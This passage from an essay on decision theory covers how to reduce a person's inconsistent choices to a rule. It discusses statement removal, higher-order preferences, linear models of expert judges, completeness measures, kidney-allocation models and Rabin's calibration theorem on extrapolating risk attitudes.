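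Ties between rankings are rarer when the preferences have different weights. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that almost every possible set of choice frequencies has a single ranking with the fewest swaps. But a short record with small whole-number counts can easily produce a tie. A near-tie may be just as worrying, since one more answer could change the ranking.

Cycles are only one kind of inconsistency. People can also violate independence and continuity in their preferences about lotteries. niplav tried to extend the analysis to these preferences but found no satisfactory way to represent all the possible violations. The swaps index can be extended to lotteries by considering only rankings that follow expected utility. Any such ranking contradicts at least one of the two Allais choices, so the index for someone who made each choice once is 1/2. The index is the same whether the analyst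 gives up the preference for Gamble 1 or for Gamble 4, so the method doesn't help to decide between Savage's answer and its opposite.

### Removing whole statements

People often express preferences as general statements instead of separate comparisons. "I prefer the sea to the mountains," for example, covers many possible holidays. If such a statement conflicts with others, removing just one of the comparisons it implies may leave a set that doesn't match anything the person said.

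Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, therefore remove whole statements. One of their examples has two features with two values each. In terms of holidays, the five statements could be:

1. I prefer the sea to the mountains, whatever the season.
2. In summer, I prefer the sea to the mountains.
3. If I go to the mountains, I prefer summer to winter.
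4. For the same destination, I prefer winter to summer.
5. In the same season, I prefer the mountains to the sea.

These statements produce eight cycles among the four possible holidays. Eliminating the cycles requires removing at least two statements, either 3 and 5 or 4 and 5. Removing 3 and 5 changes fewer comparisons, because statement 3 applies only to the mountains while statement 4 applies to both destinations. An analyst who instead removed as few individual comparisons as possible could reject statement 4 for the mountains but keep it for the sea.

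Both solutions have to remove statement 5 because it conflicts with statements 1 and 2. But statement 2 is a special case of statement 1. If the person hadn't repeated themselves, removing statement 1 would have been as good as removing statement 5. Counting statements therefore gives more weight to whatever the person says more than once, so an analyst should remove redundant statements before looking for the smallest repair.

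Rauer and colleagues prove that finding the fewest statements to remove and finding the removal that changes the fewest comparisons are both NP-complete. Their program avoids some of the difficulty by considering only a few cycles at first. It finds the best way to break those, adds any remaining cycles to the problem, and solves it again. With nine features and about 4,000 comparisons, it took at most 90 seconds to find the removal that changed the fewest comparisons. A program that could remove any individual comparison took more than 10,000 seconds on a problem of that size.

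Each test of the program combined three consistent sets of computer-generated statements to imitate three people with different preferences. For simple conditional statements, removing as few statements as possible changed 6% more comparisons than necessary on average, while changing as few comparisons as possible removed 61% more statements than necessary. With more complex statements, which could also make some features less important than others, the figures were 30% and 56%. Removing the fewest statements therefore seems the better compromise, although one person's real contradictions may be quite different from random disagreements among three imaginary people.

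The repairs were also large. In the nine-feature problems, the program had to remove more than a third of roughly 470 simple statements. A person might reasonably deny that the remaining statements summarize their preferences, even if no smaller repair was possible.

### Weighting by higher-order preferences

All the methods so far use only how often or how strongly a person prefers one option to another. But people also have higher-order preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may wish they were more generous, or want their sympathy for strangers to count for more than their irritation with them. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, has proposed using higher-order preferences to resolve conflicts among a person's other preferences. He wanted to give an AI system a utility function that adequately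 represents a person, but a human analyst would follow the same steps.

The analyst starts with simple comparisons that the person makes in their own thinking, where one thing changes and everything else stays fixed, such as being rich instead of poor. To find these, the analyst asks short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to push the person towards an answer, and records how strongly the person holds each preference. The analyst then groups similar preferences, extends them to cases the person hasn't considered, puts them on a common scale, and adds them up according to their weights.

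Higher-order preferences change the weights of other preferences. If someone wishes they cared less about status, their preferences about status count for less. But higher-order preferences don't automatically override the others, so a vague wish to live by a formal code of conduct need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. To avoid circularity, each higher-order preference can apply only to preferences at lower levels. People may also have preferences about the process itself, such as wanting the final result to favour simple principles, and these can change how the analyst combines the rest.

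Armstrong suggests using a smoothed version of the minimum, rather than an ordinary sum, to combine some preferences about what kind of person to be. In a sum, a large enough gain in one thing makes up for any loss in another. The smoothed minimum gives the least satisfied preference the most influence, so someone who wants to be both honest and kind could not make up for a complete loss of honesty with a little more kindness.

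Higher-order preferences can change a ranking completely. In the three-option example, let A be an evening of television, B an evening class and C a walk. If the person disowns their preference for a walk over television, the analyst can give it no weight, which removes the cycle and leaves the ranking television, class, walk. If they instead disown their preference for television over the class, the strongest of the three preferences, the ranking becomes class, walk, television.

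This is attractive because the person decides which of their preferences matter, even when a passing desire is strong. But the result then depends heavily on whether their higher-order preferences are good. Critics have objected that many people have terrible ones, and that acting on what people say about how to reason could be disastrous. For example, a person might disown their sympathy for outsiders because they have absorbed a cruel ideology. Armstrong answers that ordinary preferences should get more weight in such cases. That seems sensible, but someone has to identify those cases, and they can't do it by relying on the person's own higher-order preferences.

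Another objection concerns the step from simple comparisons to general ones. One critic values the existence of happy conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. No method of combining preferences can help until someone works out what this preference means in unfamiliar cases. Armstrong agreed that existing machine-learning techniques couldn't do this, but he thought the problem belonged to an earlier stage, when the analyst connects a person's concepts to the world.

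Some choices in the method are also arbitrary, as Armstrong acknowledges. He has no general argument for when to use a sum and when to use a smoothed minimum, or for how strong a higher-order preference must be before it changes the process. He hopes that any reasonable version will avoid terrible results, partly because the process includes the person's strong general preferences, such as one against killing people. He also lacks a full solution for preferences that refer to themselves. For example, a preference for simple values is itself simple, so it could increase its own weight, while a simple preference for complicated values could undermine itself.

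## Testing how much the summary leaves out

Any rule short enough to be useful will disagree with some of the person's answers. An analyst can count the disagreements by testing the rule on answers they didn't use to build it, but can't tell from the count what caused them. The rule may leave out something the person cares about, or the person may have answered carelessly. Psychologists have the clearest evidence on this from experts such as doctors, because a later outcome often shows whether the expert or the rule was right.

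### Models of expert judges

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analysed ratings made by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

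The formulas predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses (1 would be perfect and 0 useless), and the typical formula's had a correlation of 0.31. Of the 29 psychologists, 25 were less accurate than their own formulas. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. Neither the psychologists nor their formulas did well compared with the best linear formula for these patients, which was fitted to the diagnoses themselves and had a correlation of 0.46.

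Later studies found a larger gain. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 sets of judgements on topics ranging from intelligence to rain. On average, people's judgements correlated 0.55 with the outcomes, compared with 0.64 for linear models of the same people. The version published in 2008 covers 249 sets.

The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent and formulas aren't. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, and random variation of this kind can only make the ratings less accurate. But a formula also leaves out any real insight that doesn't fit a weighted sum. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

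formula's correlation − psychologist's correlation = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula fitted to them, Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear formula for them, and G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, so it is positive if the psychologist's departures from the formula tend to be in the right direction. The first term is the gain from removing those departures, and the second is the loss. For the typical psychologist:

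0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 − 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.072 − 0.046 = 0.026

The formulas therefore left out something useful, but removing the inconsistency improved accuracy by more than the omission reduced it. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings supports this explanation. Averaging had already removed much of the random variation, and the average rating had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a formula fitted to it reached only 0.33.

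It is tempting to conclude that the formulas worked because they captured each expert's principles and applied them consistently. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives a reason for doubt. He and Bernard Corrigan built formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each feature counted for or against. They compared these with models of the judges, and with formulas that gave every feature equal weight, on five sets of data that included Goldberg's:

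| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

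The random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights always did better. This happens because formulas with quite different weights often give similar results. If two features vary equally and independently, a formula that counts the first twice as much as the second has a correlation of 0.80 with one that does the reverse.

The exact weights hardly affect how accurate the predictions are. This is convenient for predicting grades but a problem for summarising preferences, where the aim is to learn the weights. A rule could match most of a person's choices about kidneys and still be badly wrong about how many years of life they think a dependent is worth.

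All of these studies also had an outcome to check against. Karelaia and Hogarth had to exclude studies that didn't. No later event will show which patient should have received the kidney, so an analyst can't show that a rule is better than the person, as Goldberg could, but can show that it is more consistent. On a contested pair, a rule that always gives the person's usual answer will match their next answer more often than their own previous answer does, though this doesn't establish that the usual answer is right.

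### The broken-leg case

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* began this line of research, gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include them. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

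Experts do seem to know some things that the summary leaves out. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, linear models left part of people's judgements and part of the outcome unexplained. The correlation between these unexplained parts was 0.13 when people had to find the relevant information for themselves, but only 0.03 when researchers gave it to them. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that the first group used information that the researchers had left out of their models.

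People can find a "broken leg", a fact that seems to justify overriding the formula, in almost any case where they dislike its answer. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although he knew of no clinician who had done better. A formula's errors may be more obvious than a clinician's because everyone can see the fact the formula left out.

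A rule that summarizes someone's preferences can also leave out a rare fact that should change the decision, like the professor's broken leg. Suppose a rule for allocating kidneys counts years of life gained, dependents and time on the waiting list, and one of the patients needs a kidney because she gave one of hers to a stranger years ago. Many people would want to put her first, but the rule doesn't take past donation into account. We find out the next day whether the exception for the professor was justified, but for the donor, the analyst can only ask whether the person making the exception would make it for every past donor, including unsympathetic ones. If they would, the rule needs another feature, and if they wouldn't, they may simply have liked this patient.

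### Completeness

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how low it could have been. Even an ideal rule will fail to predict some answers if people sometimes change theirs. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model both with a naive guess and with the best prediction that anyone could make from the same information:

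completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

As an invented example, suppose guessing is wrong about 50% of someone's choices, a summary is wrong about 20%, and the best possible rule using the recorded features is wrong about 12%. The summary's completeness is (50 − 20)/(50 − 12), or about 79%. If the lowest achievable error were 18% instead, the same summary would be about 94% complete, and searching for a better formula would hardly be worthwhile.

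Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that predicts, for each question, the average answer people gave to it in the rest of the data. The method requires many answers to each question, so an analyst who has asked one person each question only once can't use it.

One of their examples uses data from 179 Swiss university students, who stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive guess was the lottery's average payout. The researchers tested a simple expected utility rule against cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 model. Like Buchak's rule, prospect theory allows people to weight outcomes by something other than their probabilities, but it also treats gains and losses differently.

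| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory captures nearly everything anyone could predict from the prizes and probabilities, even though its raw error looks mediocre. Expected utility captures very little, and its small advantage over the naive guess is within the margin of error. An analyst who insists on the four axioms would lose most of the predictable pattern in these answers.

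That doesn't settle whether to keep the axioms, since some of the pattern may be mistakes. The test also covered only one family of utility functions, with a single adjustable number, and only lotteries with two outcomes. It pooled all the students, so differences between them counted as unpredictable. A prediction for a particular student could be much better than the table's.

Completeness also depends on the questions asked. Fudenberg and colleagues used one model to predict how people play unfamiliar games. It was 68% complete on a broad set of games but 97% complete on games where one action was by far the best reply to an opponent playing at random. Similarly, an analyst could raise a summary's score by asking mostly easy questions, such as the kidney pairs on which almost everyone agrees.

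### Flexible models

The lookup table is 100% complete by definition, but it only lists past answers. It makes no prediction about a fifty-first lottery, just as a preference for "an apple when a pear was on offer" implies nothing about any other choice. A high score is impressive only if the model could easily have scored low. Fudenberg and colleagues concede that they can't tell from their data whether prospect theory describes people well or is flexible enough to fit almost any table.

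In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Liang propose a second measure, restrictiveness, to separate these explanations. To calculate it, the researcher generates many artificial patterns of behaviour, fits the model to each and measures how badly it fits. We learn almost nothing about people from a model that fits invented behaviour as closely as real behaviour. A good model is complete and restrictive, meaning that it fits what people do and rules out much of what they don't. These aims tend to conflict, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), which attributes the high completeness of machine-learning algorithms to their flexibility.

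Another approach, used in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), is to score a theory across all the parameter values that are plausible under the theory before it is fitted to data. The usual measure uses only the best-fitting values. Under the new score, a theory that allows many poorly fitting values ranks lower.

A summary that will be used on unfamiliar decisions should also be tested on unfamiliar questions. In the lottery study, the researchers fitted and tested each model on different answers to the same 50 lotteries. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) reports a harder test of how well models predict the values people put on lotteries in data from other settings. Flexible algorithms did better than standard economic models when both were fitted and tested on the same kind of data, but the economic models did better on the new data. This is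 encouraging for short formulas, although the new data still came from people valuing lotteries.

### Larger models of human choice

Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, estimated what short formulas miss by collecting people's choices between the gambles in roughly 10,000 pairs. They trained neural networks, which are flexible statistical models, to predict the choices. Some networks had to follow a theory such as expected utility or prospect theory, while others had more freedom. With this much data, the freer networks predicted better than the classic theories. Much of the improvement came from accounting for context, because people treated a gamble's prizes and probabilities differently depending on the other gamble in the pair.

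This kind of loss is different from a badly chosen weight. If the value a person gives a gamble depends on the alternative, their choices can form a cycle, as Maurice's did, and no consistent rule can reproduce a cycle. Part of what the classic theories leave out may therefore be something any consistent rule would have to leave out. Peterson and colleagues recovered much of the improvement by combining a few simple rules, with the mixture depending on the pair of gambles, so the missing part wasn't hopelessly complicated. However, their model describes people in general and provides no way to learn how a particular person decides.

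*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger attempt at prediction. The researchers took a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, and trained it further on written descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It still predicted better when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and it also did well on some tasks in areas that its training hadn't covered.

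So the specialised formulas had missed some regularities, and at least some of the gain carried over to new tasks. But Centaur isn't useful as a summary, because it contains tens of billions of adjustable numbers and nobody can read off what they imply about how much a dependent counts. It is more useful as a benchmark, with a role similar to the lookup table's, in areas with too many possible questions to ask each one repeatedly.

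Critics of Centaur doubt that it explains anything about human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition and argues that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a task in which a person's first choice affects which second choice they face. Some people plan ahead using the odds, while others repeat whatever was rewarded before. Centaur reproduces the mixture of the two strategies found among people, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead.

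This criticism matters for a decision procedure because two models that agree on every familiar task can disagree about an unfamiliar one if they reach their answers differently. Someone who only wants to predict the next experiment can ignore it. Centaur's new tasks were still psychology experiments, so researchers could compare its predictions with what people did, which nobody can do for a choice about the next thousand years.

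### Thresholds and tallying in kidney decisions

Vijay Keswani and colleagues interviewed people in 2025 about how they decide who should get a kidney. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the shortcuts they used. Some people used a threshold, such as caring whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others tallied how many features favoured each patient, without considering by how much. A linear formula can't express either shortcut exactly.

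An invented example shows why a test of accuracy may not reveal the difference. Suppose someone treats having any dependents as worth 10 extra years of life, and the patients in the record have zero, one or two dependents equally often. The person's values for these cases are 0, 10 and 10, so the best-fitting straight-line formula adds 5 years per dependent. When a patient with two dependents is compared with a patient who has one, the formula gives the wrong answer only if the patient with one would gain up to 5 more years than the other. Most pairs in the record won't be that close. But when a patient with six dependents is compared with a patient who has one, the formula gives the first an advantage of 25 years, while the person would give none.

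Cousins and colleagues used a model that can represent such shortcuts. It converts each feature into a score, which can jump at a threshold or level off, adds up each patient's scores, and turns the difference between the patients' totals into a choice. One feature can also change how the others count. They fitted a separate model to 70% of the answers from each of 55 people in Boerstler and colleagues' data, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy averaged 90% in both of the studies that supplied the data. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, averaged 90% in one study and 89% in the other.

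The fitted rules could differ a lot even when their accuracies were close. For one participant, the new model was right 78% of the time and logistic regression 76%, a gap well within the variation between repeated tests. Both models gave the most importance to dependents and alcohol, and almost none to past crimes. But in the new model, the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and the years a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents, a condition that a formula with one fixed weight for each feature can't include.

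It is hard to know whether this participant thinks that way, so the researchers also tested the method on five simulated people, whose known rules were based on the interviews. One simulated person gave a point each for the longer gain in life, having any dependents and waiting more than six years, with some random error. The new model recovered the thresholds for dependents and waiting time, but logistic regression didn't. Across the five simulated people, the new model was right 89% of the time on average, against 85% for logistic regression. This shows that the method can find thresholds when they exist, but real people may use shortcuts that it doesn't allow for, and may describe their thinking inaccurately in an interview. The researchers say they still need to test whether users understand and trust the fitted models.

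### Losses that average accuracy hides

An analyst who reports one accuracy figure for a summary should also look separately for five kinds of loss.

1. Strength. Two rules may each be wrong about 10% of choices, one on close calls and the other on choices the person would never give up. Asking how strongly the person holds each preference, and giving more weight to errors on the strong ones, separates the two rules. The HodgeRank residual also uses strengths, but it is only as good as the ratings.
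2. Context. A rule may work well for choices between bets and badly for prices, or well with one wording and badly with another. The analyst should calculate its accuracy separately for each type of question.
3. Reasons. Someone may reject a rule that predicts them well once they read it in plain words. One participant in the kidney interviews worried about AI systems because "they don't think like a human", and might have the same objection to a formula that counts each extra child.
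4. Incomparability. If every question requires a choice, a person who can't compare two options still has to pick one, and the rule will treat the answer as a preference. The analyst can let people decline to choose, and then improve one option slightly. Someone who found the options equally good should now prefer the improved one, while someone who couldn't compare them may still be unable to.
5. Rare cases. If 5 questions out of 1,000 involve a patient who once donated a kidney, a rule that gets all five wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. The analyst needs to ask extra questions about features that are rare in the record but likely to matter in the decisions the rule is for.

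## Extending the summary to larger stakes and quantities

Asking more questions helps only if the person has some basis for answering them. Otherwise, the analyst has to extrapolate from choices involving smaller stakes or quantities, and the results can be absurd even if the rule reproduces every recorded choice. Economists have worked out one example in detail, using a bet many people would turn down.

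### Rabin's calibration theorem

Suppose a woman refuses a coin toss in which she would lose $100 or gain $110. Economists who use expected utility usually explain such caution with a concave utility function over total wealth, which means each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that this explanation has an absurd consequence. If she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, she must also refuse a coin toss in which she would lose $1,000 or gain any sum, however large.

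Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simpler proof of a slightly weaker result, in which the larger loss is $1,680. Let u(w) be the utility of having wealth w, and let u′(w) be her marginal utility, the value to her of one more dollar at that wealth. If she refuses the coin toss, then

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100)

Because u is concave, each of the 110 dollars she might gain is worth at least u′(w + 110), and each of the 100 dollars she might lose is worth at most u′(w − 100). Therefore

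110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100)

These two wealth levels are $210 apart. Since she refuses the bet at every wealth level, her marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of its previous value each time she becomes $210 richer.

Now measure utility in units of her current marginal utility, so that one more dollar is worth 1. The first $210 she gains is worth at most 210, the next $210 at most 10/11 of that, and so on. All possible gains together are worth at most

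210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

In the other direction, the minimum cost of each $210 she loses is 1.1 times the minimum for the $210 before it. Eight such losses, or $1,680 in all, cost her at least

210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402

This is more than any gain can be worth, so she must refuse.

Comparing whole blocks of money lowers the figure to Rabin's $1,000. Let one unit be the utility of her last $100. Her refusal means that the next $110 is worth at most one unit. If she had that $110, she would still refuse the bet, so a second $110 is worth no more than the last $100 of the first, which is at most 10/11 of a unit. Continuing in this way, all possible gains are worth at most 11 units. Losing $200 costs her at least 2 units, and the minimum cost of each further $200 is 1.1 times the previous minimum. Losing $1,000 therefore costs at least

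2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) ≈ 12.2 units

Nobody can observe a person at every level of wealth, so Rabin also considered someone who refuses the bet only when her wealth is below $300,000. Above that limit her utility might rise in a straight line, and she could accept a bet with a large enough gain. But at a wealth of $290,000 she must still refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million. This follows from adding up her utility in blocks. The gains up to the limit add at most 11 units, and at the limit an extra dollar adds less than a five-thousandth of the utility it added at $290,000. The rest of the $12 million adds at most about 20.5 units, for a total of 31.5, whereas losing $2,000 reduces her utility by at least 31.9.

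*Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2006) shows that a much narrower range of wealth levels is enough for similar results. Suppose someone would refuse the $100 bet at their present wealth and at any wealth up to $20,000 higher. They must then refuse to pay even four cents for a ticket with a 1-in-100,000 chance of winning $10 million, although its average payout is $100.

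Hardly anyone would refuse these larger bets. But an analyst who had recorded only small bets would find no inconsistency, because a concave utility function would fit every refusal and the loss would be zero. The inconsistency appears only when the analyst works out what the function implies for larger bets and asks the person about them.

### Three explanations

The proof assumes that the woman maximises expected utility, that her utility depends on her total wealth, and that she would refuse the small bet at a wide range of wealth levels. If she would accept the large bets, at least one of these assumptions is false. Rabin and Richard Thaler blamed expected utility and wrote in 2001 that economists should recognise it as an "ex-hypothesis".

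Cox and Sadiraj blame the second assumption. The axioms behind expected utility don't specify what the outcomes are, so a theorist can define utility over gains and losses of income. In one of their examples, losing y dollars lowers utility by about 0.9y, and gaining y dollars raises it by y^0.9. At any level of wealth, a person with this function refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would need a gain of at least $149 to accept. Refusing that bet is consistent with ordinary attitudes to larger ones, since the same person accepts an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining $3,412.

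Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, replies that this is reference dependence and no longer expected utility as most economists understand it. Under reference dependence, people judge outcomes as changes from a starting point, which can move with the description of the choice. Wakker thinks people refuse the small bets mainly because of loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If losses count for twice as much as gains, as experiments often find, the woman values the coin toss at ½ × 110 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −45 and refuses it.

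Wakker largely agrees with Cox and Sadiraj about how people behave, and part of their dispute is over the name. Whatever the name, a movable starting point affects a decision procedure. Suppose someone gives the woman $100 and then offers her the coin toss. She refuses, because she now sees the $100 as hers to lose. Suppose they instead offer her a choice between $100 for certain and an even chance of $210 or nothing. She sees every outcome as a gain, and she takes the gamble because its average payout is $105. Her final wealth after each option is the same in both cases, so only the frame has changed. An analyst who defines outcomes as changes can reproduce both answers, but the rule will give different advice depending on whether someone describes a policy as a gain or a loss, as in the problem about the disease that threatens 600 people.

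Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, tested the possible causes experimentally. Besides loss aversion, people might refuse the bet because they give a 50% chance of winning less than half the weight. The researchers therefore measured the chance of winning to which each participant gave exactly half the weight (63% for one participant) and offered a bet with that chance instead. Any refusal that depended on the weights should then disappear. They concluded that loss aversion was the only cause of the paradox, with no contribution from probability weighting or the curvature of utility. They asked people to accept or reject each bet because earlier work suggested that this wording brings out the most loss aversion, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. *Rabin's Paradox for Health Outcomes* (2019) reports a direct test with health in place of money and suggests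 that the problem may be pervasive there too.

Loss aversion probably isn't the only reason for caution about small sums. *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (Cox and Sadiraj, 2001) draws its main evidence from an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which 175 people chose between pairs of lotteries with no possible losses. In one choice, 81% took the safer lottery even though the riskier one had a higher average payout.

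Cox and Sadiraj also argue that loss aversion can't protect a theory from results like Rabin's. Suppose a person prefers any sure sum above $75 to an even chance of ending up with $75 less or $110 more. All the outcomes are gains, so loss aversion plays no part. With standard probability weights, prospect theory then implies that the person would rather have $6,000 for certain than a gamble with equal chances of paying $4,000 or a larger sum, no matter how large. Wakker accepts the mathematics but thinks few people have the preference it starts from. Under the usual estimates for prospect theory, a person would take the first gamble once the sure sum reached $175. Absurd conclusions about large stakes are a problem for a theory only if people actually make the small-stakes choices that lead to them.

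### Other rules for total wealth

Giving up the independence axiom while still defining utility over total wealth doesn't automatically help. Safra and Segal prove similar results for several theories that drop independence, under assumptions about how a person's caution changes from one lottery to another. Their proof doesn't cover rules like Buchak's, which can accommodate the Allais choices. If utility is the number of dollars and r(p) = p², her rule values the small coin toss at −100 + ¼ × 210 = −47.5, so the person refuses it, but will risk $1,000 on a coin toss if the possible gain is more than $3,000. The rule therefore gives sensible answers to both questions without referring to gains and losses.

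But its answer to the small bet depends on treating the bet as the only risk in the person's life. People's wealth is already uncertain, since their investments can fall or their boilers can break. Whatever target we set for the woman's final wealth, winning the coin toss would lift her to it from as much as $110 below, and losing would drop her below it from as much as $100 above. Unless she was much more likely to finish just above the target than just below it, the bet improves her chance of reaching it.

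If this is true of every target, refusing the bet violates dominance. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much other risk this requires. For the $100 bet, a standard deviation of about $1,600 is enough under one common probability distribution, and about $2,000 under another. If her wealth is normally distributed around $100,000 and can't fall below zero, the required standard deviation is about $10,500. Someone with $100,000 in an American index fund already faces a standard deviation of roughly $15,000 over a year.

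Rich people should therefore take such bets under almost any theory that considers all their risks together. Yet in a survey of an American bank's clients with median wealth over $10 million, 71% turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. They either violated dominance or considered the bet in isolation, which economists call narrow framing. Narrow framing seems far more likely. If so, their refusals are poor evidence of how they would want to handle a risk to their whole fortune, because they weren't thinking about their whole fortune when they answered.

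### Doubts about the small refusals

Perhaps people wouldn't refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth. As Cox and Sadiraj observe, it is almost impossible to test one person at every level of wealth up to $300,000. Bleichrodt and colleagues argue from comparisons between people instead. If most people refuse the bet, and slightly richer people refuse it too, then a person who refuses it today would probably still refuse it if she were slightly richer.

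Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, tried to vary each person's wealth. They gave 590 American students 28 choices between a sure sum and a gamble with a slightly higher average payout. In one choice, the sure sum was $15 and the gamble was an even chance of $7 or $25. In another, the sure sum was $135 and the gamble was an even chance of $127 or $145. Both gambles meant ending up with either $8 less or $10 more than the sure sum. They estimated that students took the sure sum 68% of the time when it was $15, but only 33% of the time when it was $135. They concluded that the assumption behind Rabin's theorem was false for these students.

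The result is striking, but it isn't good evidence for utility of total wealth. An extra $120 is tiny compared with what most students will earn in their lives, so a student who thought about total wealth should hardly have noticed it. Losing $8 probably seems less important beside $135 than beside $15. Every option was also a gain, so the experiment didn't test whether the students would refuse to risk money they already considered theirs. Bleichrodt and colleagues make the related objection that a theory without reference points can't distinguish between these two situations.

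The theorem also depends on known probabilities. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) proves that when the probabilities are the person's own judgements, refusing one gamble commits them to refusing only gambles that are unambiguously worse. This limits where the theorem applies, since most large decisions don't come with known odds. But an analyst learns nothing more from this result about what the person would want at large stakes.

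Loss aversion combined with narrow framing is the most convincing explanation of why people refuse small bets, so an analyst shouldn't estimate someone's attitude to large risks from their choices about small ones. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to choose well should be close to neutral about small risks, which would mean treating many of the recorded refusals as mistakes. An analyst who is reluctant to do that can keep the refusals as a record of how the person handles small bets and ask separately about large ones. Learning that someone would risk a tenth of their savings for an even chance of doubling them is more useful than learning how they would respond to any number of $100 bets.

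### Two rules that agree on small numbers

Extrapolation can fail even when nobody has made a mistake and the recorded choices are perfectly reasonable. Suppose a person has made many choices between programmes that would save up to 100 lives. One analyst fits a linear rule, which values saving n lives at n. Another fits a capped rule:

v(n) = 10,000 × (1 − e^(−n/10,000))

This function rises almost in a straight line at first, then levels off, and never exceeds 10,000.

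| Lives saved | Linear rule | Capped rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 952 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,321 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 10,000 |

At 100 lives the rules differ by only 0.5%. Under the linear rule, saving 50 people for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of saving 100. Under the capped rule, it is slightly better than that gamble but worse than an even chance of saving 101. If people change their answers to close questions as often as they did in the kidney study, no realistic set of answers could reveal such a small difference.

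Suppose the choice is between saving 10,000 people for certain and a 1% chance of saving a billion. The linear rule values the gamble at 10 million and the certain option at 10,000, so it recommends the gamble. The capped rule values the gamble at 100 and the certain option at 6,321, so it recommends the certain option. Under the capped rule, a gamble is worth taking over the certain 10,000 only if its chance of success is above 63%, however many lives it could save.

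The recommendation depends on the height of the cap as well as on whether there is one. If the analyst replaces 10,000 with 1 million in both places in the formula, the certain option is worth about 9,950 and the gamble 10,000, so the rule narrowly recommends the gamble. At 100 lives, this version differs from the linear rule by 0.005%. The analyst could not determine from the record which cap to use.

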